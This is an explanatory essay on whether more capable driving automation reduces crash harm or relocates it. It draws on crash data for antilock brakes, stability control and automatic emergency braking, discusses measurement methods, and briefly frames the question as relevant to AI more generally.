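# Does more capable driving automation reduce harm or relocate it, and what does that say about AI?

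## How to tell reduced harm from relocated harm

Driving automation uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. It has reached the public in steps over about five decades, from antilock brakes, which release and reapply the brakes when a wheel locks, to taxis with nobody at the wheel. Insurers, regulators and manufacturers have counted crashes along the way, so there is a long public record of what happens as machines take over more of a dangerous task.

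More capable automation may have lowered the total harm from driving, or it may have moved part of that harm to other crashes, other people and new kinds of failure. Which of these has happened matters beyond cars, because many people expect general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and software agents, to become safer as it becomes more capable.

### Levels of automation

The standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, a human does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, but not both. A Level 2 system, usually called partial automation, handles both, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions, but the human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over within set areas and conditions, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere.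 The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, uses the same definitions in its crash-reporting rules. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) mainly distinguishes Level 2, which counts as driver assistance, from Level 3, where an "automated driving system" begins.

The levels of driving automation describe how the driver and the system divide the work, not how well the system drives. A Level 2 car still needs someone watching it, even though it may cope with roads all over the country that a Level 4 taxi never enters.

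When counting harm, it matters whether a feature acts only in an emergency or drives continuously. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when its sensors predict a collision ahead. It acts for a second or two, and on most trips not at all, so it is classed as Level 0 however advanced its software is. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, and lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, run for minutes or hours. With both switched on, the driver's job changes from driving to watching a machine drive. Both emergency and continuous features can do harm by braking when they should not or by making drivers complacent, but continuous features also create long stretches in which the driver's attention may lapse just when the machine makes a mistake.

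The difference also affects the evidence. AEB is normally on unless the driver turns it off, so a car built with it probably had it working at the time of a crash. Lane centring works only when the driver turns it on, so a factory record doesn't show whether it was in use.

### Four ways for harm to move

Relocated harm is harm that a feature adds elsewhere while reducing the harm its designers meant to prevent. It takes four forms.

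Harm can move to other crash types. A car that brakes hard automatically may avoid the car in front but be hit from behind. Harm can also move to other people, such as pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other cars, who didn't choose the feature. It can come from new kinds of crashes that a human driver would hardly ever cause, such as when software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and stops the car on an open motorway. It can also come from more or riskier driving, since people who feel protected may follow more closely, glance at a phone, or set out on a long night drive they would otherwise have put off.

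These forms overlap. When a car brakes suddenly and the driver behind runs into it, the harm falls on someone else, in a different type of crash, and perhaps because of a new failure. Anyone adding up the harm has to count that crash only once.

The offset share measures how much of the benefit such crashes cancel. It is the harm they add divided by the harm the feature prevents. At 0 the feature only reduces harm, at 1 it only relocates it, and above 1 it increases total harm.

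### An invented example

Suppose cars have 100 crashes per 100 million miles, of which 30 are rear-end crashes. A new feature halves the rear-end crashes to 15, but the other 70 rise by 5%, to 73.5. The total falls by 11.5, to 88.5. The feature prevents 15 crashes and adds 3.5, so the offset share is 3.5/15, or 23%.

Now suppose people enjoy driving the new cars and drive 13% more. The crash rate per mile stays at 88.5, but the number of crashes goes back to 100.

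| Situation | Rear-end crashes | All other crashes | Total | Other crashes as share of total | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feature | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70% | – |
| Only rear-end crashes fall | 15 | 70 | 85 | 82% | 0 |
| Other crashes also rise by 5% | 15 | 73.5 | 88.5 | 83% | 23% |
| The same, with 13% more driving | 17 | 83 | 100 | 83% | 100% |

Whether the bottom row is a failure depends on whether you are a driver or a pedestrian. The drivers got 13% more travel for the same number of crashes, which many of them would consider worthwhile. A pedestrian who lives beside the road got no benefit. Statistics per mile reflect the drivers' benefit, while statistics per person or per year come closer to showing how the pedestrian is affected.

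The example also treats all crashes as equal, though they differ in severity. If one in ten of the prevented rear-end crashes would have injured someone, compared with four in ten of the added crashes, the feature prevents 1.5 injury crashes and adds 1.4. The offset share rises from 23% to 93%, so readers need to know which crashes it counts before they can interpret it.

#### Changed mix, changed rate

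The figures in the column of shares are correct but can easily mislead. When only rear-end crashes fall, every other type makes up more of the total, though none has become more common. The share of other crashes rises from 70% to 82% without relocation and to 83% with it, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the shares alone.

A finding that cars with some feature have "a higher proportion" of crashes at junctions, or with pedestrians, is not evidence that the feature causes such crashes. Such evidence requires a rate, which is the number of crashes of one type divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of driving in which a crash could occur, and researchers usually measure it in miles.

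Rates can also mislead because benefits tend to be easier to detect than offsets. A feature's benefit falls mostly on the one crash type it was designed to prevent, while the added harm may be spread thinly across all the others. If the example involved two equal groups of cars, one with the feature and one without, and crashes varied only by chance, the halving of rear-end crashes would become statistically significant at the usual 95% level after about 80 million miles in each group. The 5% rise in other crashes would take about 4.5 billion miles. A medium-sized study can therefore detect the whole benefit, miss the offset, and truthfully report "no significant increase" in other crashes.

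### What the records leave out

Three kinds of data supply most of the evidence, and each has a different hole in it.

Insurance claims cover a great many cars and arrive quickly. In the United States, they are pooled by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurer-funded sister body of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The usual measure is claim frequency, the number of claims per insured vehicle per year. Extra driving raises this number, an effect that mileage-based rates would hide. Insurers also separate damage to the customer's own car from damage and injury the customer caused to others, so harm that moved between those groups should leave some trace. Claims do not show whether a feature was on. If cars with lane centring have fewer claims, the reason may be the lane centring, the automatic braking in the same options package, or the sort of person who buys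 the package.

Police reports describe a crash far better, recording which part of the car made contact, what the driver was doing, who was hurt, the light and the weather. But they miss about half of crashes, mostly minor ones. A large body of research using these reports comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses data pooled by carmakers and NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) links factory records of 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers to police reports from 16 states, and finds that 7.7 million of those vehicles were in crashes. Even a dataset this large has gaps. Over 90% of the pedestrian collisions in the police data involved an injury, which the researchers think is partly due to biases in what gets reported, and they excluded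 pedestrian crashes with no recorded injury from the analysis.

PARTS judged the lane features only on crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, because when two cars collide after one drifts out of its lane, the police data do not show which one drifted. That is reasonable, but it leaves out collisions in which a steering error would hurt people in another car, so the study could miss harm relocated to them. The factory records also show only what equipment a car had when new, not whether it was on.

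#### The Standing General Order

The third source depends on whether the feature was in use. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The window is deliberately broad, so it covers cases where the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, and even cases where an attempt to switch the system on failed.

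Under the current rules, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems (Level 3 and up), the same deadline applies to a crash after which any vehicle needs towing. Companies with these systems must also report crashes with lesser property damage once a month.

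The crash reports do not include mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, notes that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more reports than its rival may simply have more cars covering more miles. A rising count does not show that danger is rising either, because the fleet is growing fast. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, Level 2 features were in more than a quarter of new vehicles from model year 2021 and about a third of those from 2023, and were available in roughly half of those from 2025. When the operator of a driverless fleet publishes its mileage, as Waymo does, researchers can compare the fleet's crash rates with those of human drivers.

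Crash counts are also hard to compare between makers, because a company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, and companies differ greatly in how much they learn. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost at once, while makers of other cars may hear nothing unless the owner complains. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, cites federal investigators' findings on how Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its partial automation. Ford found out about one from a social media post two weeks later, and about the other when the investigators called a month later. A maker that monitors its cars closely therefore looks worse on this measure than one that does not. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), covering the first 392 Level 2 crashes, warned that the number of reports was "not a meaningful safety metric". Companies had reported the severity of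 injuries in only 98 of those crashes.

The order is the best of these sources for finding new kinds of failure, where one detailed account of a car doing something no human would do can be more useful than a rate. Even for these failures, companies may ask NHTSA to keep the crash narrative confidential.

NHTSA amended its crash reporting order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. A tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. For automated driving systems, a crash with damage of $1,000 or less and none of the serious outcomes is now reportable only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or was the striking vehicle. The change was meant to filter out minor bumps in which another vehicle ran into a stationary car. That may well be sensible for finding defects, but it removes useful evidence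 of relocated harm, since a car that stops where other drivers do not expect it to would produce exactly those bumps. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary, and it still collects the serious cases. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomes the decision to keep the order but objects to the dropped categories and the lack of any real remedy for under-reporting.

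Federal agencies need periodic approval from the White House budget office to collect information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, requests three more years of approval for the order, keeps it unchanged, and announces plans to turn it into a formal regulation. Several commenters had asked for additions. NHTSA declined to require mileage, saying the order is "an early-warning mechanism" and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had also complained about the missing context, but it proposed ending Level 2 reporting altogether.

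### Quasi-induced exposure

Researchers who have police reports but no mileage often use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which takes one kind of crash as a stand-in for miles driven. They pick a target crash, which the feature should prevent, and a control crash, which it should not affect. For AEB the target is running into the car in front. The control is a hit from behind, because that is mostly the other driver's doing and happens more often the more a car is out in traffic. Then:

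effectiveness = 1 − (target ÷ control, equipped cars) ÷ (target ÷ control, unequipped cars)

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) covers small SUVs and pickups from model years 2018 to 2023. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB) struck another vehicle from behind 6,104 times and were struck from behind 25,925 times, a ratio of 0.235. Those without AEB did so 5,213 times and were struck 10,502 times, a ratio of 0.496. The ratio was therefore 53% lower with AEB, or 48% lower after adjusting for model year, state, calendar year and fleet ownership.

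The estimate is valid only if the feature doesn't change the number of control crashes. If AEB made cars brake so sharply that others ran into them, equipped cars would have more control crashes, their ratio of target to control crashes would fall, and AEB would look more effective than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature cuts target crashes from 30 to 15 but raises control crashes from 20 to 22. The true reduction in target crashes is 50%, but the formula gives 55% because it counts the added control crashes as extra benefit.

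This is a serious weakness in a method for studying relocation. The mileage study is valuable because it could test the assumption directly. Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, so the industry has some of the mileage data that the Standing General Order lacks. Per mile, cars with AEB were hit from behind 6% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 1% to 10%). A second analysis that treated each vehicle separately gave an interval of −3% to 14%, so there may be no real difference. Neither analysis showed signs of the feared increase. If the 6% is real, the formula slightly understates the benefit of AEB. PARTS also estimated that benefit from mileage alone and got 50%, close to the formula's 48%. The mileage data didn't include drivers' age or sex, so careful owners could account for some of the difference in hits from behind.

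The check covers two kinds of vehicle and one feature, so researchers have to justify the assumption again for any other vehicle or feature. For that reason, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) tests alternative control crashes. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) still sorts its cases into striking and control crashes.

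Almost all newer cars have AEB, which leaves few without it for comparison. New cars also tend to crash less for other reasons. For model years from 2020 on, the PARTS injury study therefore subtracts an estimate of the model-year effect, so that this effect is not attributed to AEB.

Even when its assumption holds, the formula can't detect extra driving. If owners of equipped cars drive 13% more, their target and control crashes both rise by 13% and the ratio doesn't change. The formula also covers only the target crashes the researcher chose. To find out whether harm has moved to crashes at junctions, for example, a researcher has to make those the target and look for a negative effectiveness, and the uncertainty is then often too wide to tell. For systems that steer a car back into its lane or keep it centred, the mileage study estimated a 13% reduction in single-vehicle road departures,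 with an interval from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction. The formula gave a 15% reduction on the same crashes, with an interval of 3% to 26%. The PARTS injury study uses the same formula for its figures on cars with lane centring.

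## Antilock brakes and electronic stability control

Antilock brakes and electronic stability control are the oldest safety automation with a complete crash record. Carmakers began fitting modern antilock brakes as standard in 1985, and US rules have required stability control, which includes antilock brakes, on all new cars since September 2011. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang (2009) followed early cars and light trucks with antilock brakes for NHTSA until most were near the end of their service lives. No such study is possible yet for lane centring or driverless taxis.

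### What the test tracks promised

Few drivers judge their braking well in an emergency. Some brake too gently and take longer to stop, while others brake so hard that the wheels lock and the tyres slide. If the front wheels lock, the car goes straight on however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, the car can spin. An antilock system senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The driver only has to press the pedal hard and hold it down, and can still steer.

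Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with antilock brakes on all four wheels. No vehicle swung sideways in 494 emergency stops in a straight line with the system on. With the system off, vehicles swung sideways in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet road sealant, and in 11 of those stops they swung by more than 45 degrees. Antilock brakes shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet surfaces, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels plough up a mound that slows the car.

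The test drivers were experts who knew to brake firmly and steer delicately, but hopes were high for ordinary drivers too. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998), a General Motors paper, cites a prediction that fitting antilock brakes to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

### What happened on the road

In January 1994, HLDI compared 1992 models that had antilock brakes as standard with the 1991 versions that lacked them. It found little or no change in the frequency or cost of collision claims. But many claims come from low-speed collisions in which antilock brakes make no difference, and the total can stay flat even if the brakes help in one type of crash and do harm in another.

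Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, found that fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24% with antilock brakes. But fatal run-off-road crashes, in which a car leaves the road and overturns or hits something fixed, rose by 28%.

Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with about ten times as many fatal crashes, from 1995 to 2007. For 60 car models, they compared model years in which few cars had antilock brakes with adjacent years in which most did. They used the ratio of target to control crashes described earlier, with a control group of mostly cars that were stationary, hit from behind or not at fault. Many models had gained airbags at about the same time, so they adjusted the counts to avoid crediting the brakes with lives that airbags had saved.

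Antilock brakes increased fatal run-off-road crashes by an estimated 9% (90% confidence interval 3% to 15%) and reduced fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals by an estimated 13% (5% to 20%). The estimated effect on all fatal crashes was a 1% reduction, with an interval from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase.

The counts also give an offset share. The table's expected number is the count for the years when few vehicles had antilock brakes, scaled by the change in control crashes.

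| Type of fatal crash | Expected if the brakes had no effect | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-off-road | 5,082 | 5,435 | +353 |
| With a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 1,789 | 1,596 | −193 |
| With another vehicle, driver at fault | 6,512 | 6,306 | −206 |
| Other | 1,287 | 1,205 | −82 |
| Total | 14,670 | 14,542 | −128 |

Antilock brakes seem to have prevented 481 fatal crashes and added 353, an offset share of 0.73. Without the "other" row, the share is 0.88. On wet, snowy and icy roads, where the brakes act most often, it is about 1.1. These figures are rough, and the interval for all fatal crashes is consistent with an overall share above 1.

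The true share may also be somewhat higher because Kahane and Dang's control group includes cars hit from behind, and antilock brakes may make those crashes more common. Any such increase would make the brakes look more effective than they are. Evans studied seven General Motors models in five states and found that, on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, with standard errors of 8 and 14 percentage points. The bias is probably small, since Evans found no such shift on dry roads, where most crashes happen.

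The benefit is much clearer for less serious crashes. Counting crashes of all severities, Kahane and Dang found 6% fewer for cars with antilock brakes and 8% fewer for light trucks, with a similar fall in crashes causing non-fatal injuries. Run-off-road crashes of cars rose by only 1%, while collisions in which the car's driver was at fault fell by 17%. Kahane and Dang estimated the economic benefit at $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion a year, which roughly covered the $6.5 billion cost even with no lives saved.

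The risk of death also moved from people outside cars with antilock brakes to the people inside them. IIHS found that occupants of cars with the brakes were more likely to be in crashes that killed them, especially crashes involving no other car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Says Death More Likely With Anti-Lock Brakes* (1996). IIHS also found that these cars were less likely to be in crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in cars without the brakes.

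### Risk compensation and the Munich taxis

One explanation is that drivers used up the extra safety by driving faster or closer to the car in front. This idea, called risk compensation, goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that people whose cars are safer than they expect will trade some of that safety for "driving intensity". He concluded that US safety standards had not reduced deaths overall. In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger version called risk homeostasis. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* describes Wilde's idea as a feedback loop like a thermostat, in which people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they find comfortable. Risk compensation is compatible with any offset share above 0, while risk homeostasis predicts a share of 1 in the long run, unless something changes how much risk people will accept.

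Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested Wilde's prediction on taxi drivers in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to cabs with and without antilock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the better-equipped cabs. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had similar crash rates but different types of crashes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

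Random assignment makes the Munich experiment unusually good evidence that antilock brakes change how people drive, but it is weaker evidence that the benefit disappears. Evans notes that the crashes the brakes apparently caused in Munich were less severe than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell. The experiment was also too imprecise to detect a small drop in crashes, such as the 2% Evans estimated from US data. And taxi drivers may have more reason than most people to use better brakes to make quicker trips.

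Other observations of drivers are mixed. In a study of 213 Norwegian taxis that Evans describes, drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. NHTSA measured the speeds of passing cars and found no significant difference between those with antilock and conventional brakes, though average speeds were slightly higher with antilock brakes at every site. Evans also asked a few hundred people whether antilock brakes had changed their driving. Many said they sometimes drove faster because of them, and nobody was confident of ever having driven slower.

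The broader theory has strong critics. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention that traces the history of risk compensation, notes that later work found Peltzman's results wrong. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams (1998) of IIHS flatly rejected Wilde's claim that road safety research had validated homeostasis. The antilock record does not fit full homeostasis well either, since crashes of all severities fell by 6% to 8%.

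People may also differ in how much they compensate. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* links three car safety systems to more speeding tickets in national records from Israel. Once the researchers accounted for parking tickets, which they treat as a sign of a driver prone to violations, the link held only where there were parking tickets too.

### Steering errors as a rival explanation

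Drivers may have run off the road because they misused the brakes, even if they drove no faster. The vibrating pedal startled some drivers, who let go of it or pumped it as they would with ordinary brakes. Others may have braked hard and jerked the steering wheel. Because antilock brakes keep the front wheels from locking, the car then turns instead of going straight on, and may leave the road out of control.

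From 1995, regulators, manufacturers and insurers taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28% in the early data to 9% in the later data, which is consistent with unfamiliarity having caused much of the increase. Risk compensation would more likely have made the increase grow, as drivers learned to trust the brakes and took more risks.

The types of crashes also suggest that steering played a part. The largest increase was in fatal crashes where a car hit a fixed object side-on, usually after starting to spin. These rose by 30% overall and 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads. Many light trucks had antilock brakes only on the rear wheels before they had them on all four. Rear-wheel systems help keep a truck straight but do not let the driver steer during hard braking, and Kahane and Dang found no increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with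 them. If drivers had become bolder just because they had antilock brakes, these crashes might have increased with rear-wheel systems too.

The steering explanation also has problems. NHTSA's research with a driving simulator and with volunteers on real roads found little evidence that drivers steered themselves off the road, though it also found little evidence that they drove more aggressively. The increase persisted after public understanding improved, and newer antilock systems had much the same problem as older ones. The researchers Harless and Hoffer suggested in 2002 that drunk drivers accounted for the early increase. In Kahane and Dang's data, however, fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads rose by 26% for drivers who had been drinking and 23% for those who had not.

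Other features of the cars probably don't explain the increase, because some General Motors models had more run-off-road crashes when they gained antilock brakes in the early 1990s and fewer when they lost them after 2000. Kahane and Dang still had no convincing explanation for the increase. Steering errors seem to account for more of the pattern than risk compensation does, but researchers haven't observed enough drivers making them to be sure.

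### Why stability control did better

Electronic stability control uses the same wheel-speed sensors and separately controlled brakes as antilock braking, and adds sensors for the steering angle, the car's rotation and its sideways acceleration. Software compares the path the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring the car back toward that path. Unlike antilock brakes, it can act when the driver has not touched the brake pedal.

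An NHTSA evaluation in 2007 compared vehicles that had stability control to the same models with only antilock brakes. Fatal run-off-road crashes were 36% lower for cars and 70% lower for light trucks with stability control, and fatal crashes of all kinds were 14% lower for cars and 28% lower for light trucks. Fatal collisions with other vehicles in which the driver was at fault also fell, so these broad categories show no sign of relocated harm. These early estimates used crashes up to 2004, when many of the cars with stability control were luxury models. But the reduction in fatal run-off-road crashes is several times larger than the 9% increase from antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang combined the two estimates and calculated that a car with both features would have 30% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than a car with neither.

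This result is strong evidence against risk homeostasis. Stability control does no more than antilock brakes to change the risk people will accept, so if the theory were right, drivers would have cancelled its benefit too. The result doesn't rule out partial compensation, since drivers may have offset part of an even larger benefit by taking more risks.

The difference most likely arises because the two features affect the driver's mistakes differently. Antilock brakes give a panicking driver more power to steer. On a wet road, hard braking may already use most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a spin that antilock brakes usually cannot stop. Stability control counteracts that spin, which is why Kahane and Dang call antilock brakes without it an "incomplete" technology.

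The kinds of crashes each system prevents matter too. Antilock brakes helped most in collisions between vehicles on wet roads, the great majority of which kill nobody. Stability control helped most in run-off-road crashes, which made up about a quarter of the fatal crashes in Kahane and Dang's data for a group of cars few of which had antilock brakes. Drivers may also compensate less for stability control because they notice it less. It can activate before they know they are in danger, whereas antilock brakes make the pedal shake.

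On motorcycles, antilock brakes seem to save lives without stability control. When IIHS (2013) and HLDI petitioned NHTSA to require antilock brakes on new motorcycles, they estimated that the brakes cut the fatal crash rate by 31% and collision claims by 20%. Some of that difference may be because more careful riders choose the brakes. But a locked wheel can throw a motorcyclist to the ground, so preventing the lock can prevent the crash, whereas with antilock brakes in a car, whether it crashes still depends on where the driver steers.

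## Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to interpret the road ahead and predict a crash, whereas stability control reacts to how the car is moving. AEB can stop a car when a distracted driver does not brake, but it can also brake when there is no danger.

### How the system decides to brake

A camera, a radar or both scan the road for vehicles in the car's path. Software then works out the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car doing 45 mph is 56 metres behind one doing 20 mph, the gap closes by about 11 metres a second, so the time to collision is 5 seconds.

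As that time runs down, the system first warns the driver and then brakes. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018), an IIHS study, describes how this worked on cars from model years 2013 to 2015. A green light shows that the system has detected a vehicle ahead, and it turns amber if the driver follows too closely. When a crash is imminent, most of the cars flash a red light on the windscreen and either beep eight times or pulse the driver's seat five times. If the driver still does nothing, the car brakes. Mazda's system also adds braking force when the driver is already pressing the pedal, according to HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025).

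Designers have to choose how late the system brakes. Braking earlier would prevent more crashes, but the car would also brake more often when its driver was about to steer around the obstacle or the vehicle ahead was about to turn out of the way.

Deciding whether to brake for a stationary car is harder at high speed because there is less time. A car doing 62 mph needs about 50 metres to stop on a dry road, even with hard braking. The camera on the General Motors cars could detect vehicles up to 60 metres away, which left less than half a second to decide. Versions with radar could detect vehicles about 110 metres away, which left about two seconds.

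Radar measures distance and speed directly but identifies objects poorly. Cameras are better at recognising objects but work less well in darkness and glare. Many newer systems combine the two, which engineers call sensor fusion, so the software can check one against the other. Carmakers have also widened the range of speeds and objects the systems can handle. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, studied early Volvos whose system worked only up to 19 mph and gave no warning before it braked. Mazda introduced pedestrian detection in model year 2018 and made it standard a year later.

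Automatic braking combined with the warning prevents many more crashes than the warning alone. General Motors cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 17% less often than the same models with neither feature, and cars with both did so 43% less often.

### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest study of AEB is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025). It matched 98 million vehicles to 21.2 million police-reported crashes and used the striking-to-struck ratio described earlier. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

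The raw counts suggest a larger effect. Cars with AEB had 115,248 striking crashes and 364,432 struck ones, while cars without it had 467,649 and 618,350, so the ratio of striking to struck crashes was 58% lower with AEB. Adjusting for differences such as driver age, weather and model year reduces the difference to 49%. The narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that AEB changed how often cars were hit from behind.

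AEB also seems to have improved. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. The later figure is less certain because PARTS adjusted for model year by assuming that the general safety trend among 2015 to 2019 models continued to 2023. If new cars became safer faster than that for other reasons, the 52% overstates AEB's effect.

Track tests partly support the idea that better systems prevent more crashes. AEB was less effective on the road in models that failed NHTSA's braking tests. But models with no test results on file did better than average, and PARTS advises caution about them because their results could be missing for many reasons.

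AEB worked less well in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and at junctions. It also worked less well in heavier vehicles, with effectiveness falling by about 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds of rated weight. AEB therefore seems to help least in the vehicles that do the most damage to whatever they hit. Weight itself may not be the cause, since heavy vehicles such as full-size pickups differ from cars in other ways.

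The reduction was also smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck, though PARTS had few of these crashes to study. IIHS found that the struck vehicle was a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck in a small portion of non-fatal rear-end crashes but in more than 40% of fatal ones. The person killed is usually the motorcyclist when a car hits a motorcycle, and more often someone in the car when it hits a heavy truck.

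### Injuries and pedestrians

In November 2025, PARTS published results by severity of injury, using the same vehicles and crashes.

| Crashes counted | Reduction in rear-end crashes with AEB (95% interval) | Reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists with pedestrian AEB (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% (48.5% to 49.7%) | 8.5% (3.6% to 13.2%) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8% to 56.8%) | 7.9% (2.1% to 13.3%) |
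| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2% to 46.9%) | 10.0% (1.5% to 17.8%) |

Even when AEB brakes too late to prevent a rear-end crash, it lowers the speed of impact, so a crash that would have injured someone may only dent a bumper. This probably helps explain why the reduction is larger for crashes with at least moderate injuries. PARTS cannot distinguish crashes AEB prevented from those it made milder.

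The benefit is smaller for the worst crashes, so a count of all crashes overstates how much of the most serious harm AEB prevents. PARTS suggests that many of the worst crashes involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed to handle. There were too few fatal crashes to estimate the effect on deaths alone reliably. A 42% reduction is still large, whereas antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes.

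AEB with pedestrian detection has done much less for people outside vehicles. In its January study, PARTS estimated a 9% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in motor vehicles. This estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustments, since the raw counts would give 26%. It also includes people on bicycles and scooters, whom some systems may have been unable to detect, so the effect on pedestrians alone could be larger.

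None of this suggests that harm moved to pedestrians. Their share of the people hit by cars with AEB is growing only because rear-end crashes have fallen much faster than pedestrian crashes.

### What Mazda's insurance claims add

Insurance claims capture many minor crashes that police reports miss. HLDI studied claims on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, covering more than 11 million insured vehicle years. Mazda sold its features in bundles, so HLDI compared cars with each bundle to cars with none. Property damage liability insurance pays for damage the driver causes to other people's vehicles and property, and collision insurance pays for damage to the driver's own car.

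| Bundle | Number of liability claims | Total cost of liability claims | Total cost of collision claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AEB and collision warning | −13% | −10% | about 0 |
| B: A plus adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and automatic high beams | −16% | −14% | +2% |
| C: B plus lane departure prevention | −19% | −21% | −3% |
| D: C plus pedestrian detection | −30% | −33% | −14% |
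| E: D plus Driver Attention Alert | −23% | −27% | −14% |
| F: E plus automatic braking in reverse | −39% | −37% | −11% |

All the reductions in liability claims are statistically significant, but in the last column only the change for bundle C is significant. The estimates for the later bundles are less precise because HLDI had few recent Mazdas without these features for comparison.

The rise from 13% to 39% does not show what each feature contributed, because the fuller bundles came on newer cars, which also had better versions of AEB. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) attributes much of the final improvement to automatic braking in reverse. This prevents low-speed bumps in car parks, which account for most insurance claims but seldom hurt anyone.

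Driver Attention Alert, which looks for signs of tiredness or inattention and suggests a break, added no measurable benefit. It starts working only after about 20 minutes at speeds between 41 and 86 mph, and it may fail where lane markings are unclear, so it may not have been active often enough to matter.

With most bundles, the average collision claim cost more. Part of the increase comes from AEB preventing cheap crashes, so the higher average does not by itself show that harm was relocated into fewer but worse crashes. Suppose a group of cars has eight claims of $3,000 and two of $15,000, for an average of $5,400. If AEB prevents four of the $3,000 claims, the average rises to $7,000, although nobody has had a worse crash and the total cost has fallen by 22%.

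Another part of the increase is real, because sensors are expensive to replace. With bundles A to C, the number of collision claims in the most expensive tenth rose. HLDI thinks the early systems did little to prevent high-speed crashes but made the cars more expensive to repair. Claims for injuries to people outside the car fell by 9% to 21% with these bundles, so the bundles probably shifted costs rather than physical harm. Owners and their insurers paid more for some repairs, while other road users had fewer damaged cars and fewer injuries. With bundles D to F, the number of the most expensive claims fell too.

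### Hits from behind

Cicchino (2017) tested whether cars with AEB are hit from behind more often. The study measured crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 states between 2010 and 2014, so it did not depend on the assumption behind the PARTS method. Cars with both a warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often but were hit from behind 20% more often.

If the braking caused that whole increase, AEB relocated a lot of harm. For a car that would otherwise be as likely to rear-end another vehicle as to be rear-ended, AEB would add 20 crashes for every 50 it prevented, an offset share of 0.4. In PARTS's January data, cars without AEB were rear-ended about a third more often than they rear-ended another vehicle, which would raise the share to 0.53.

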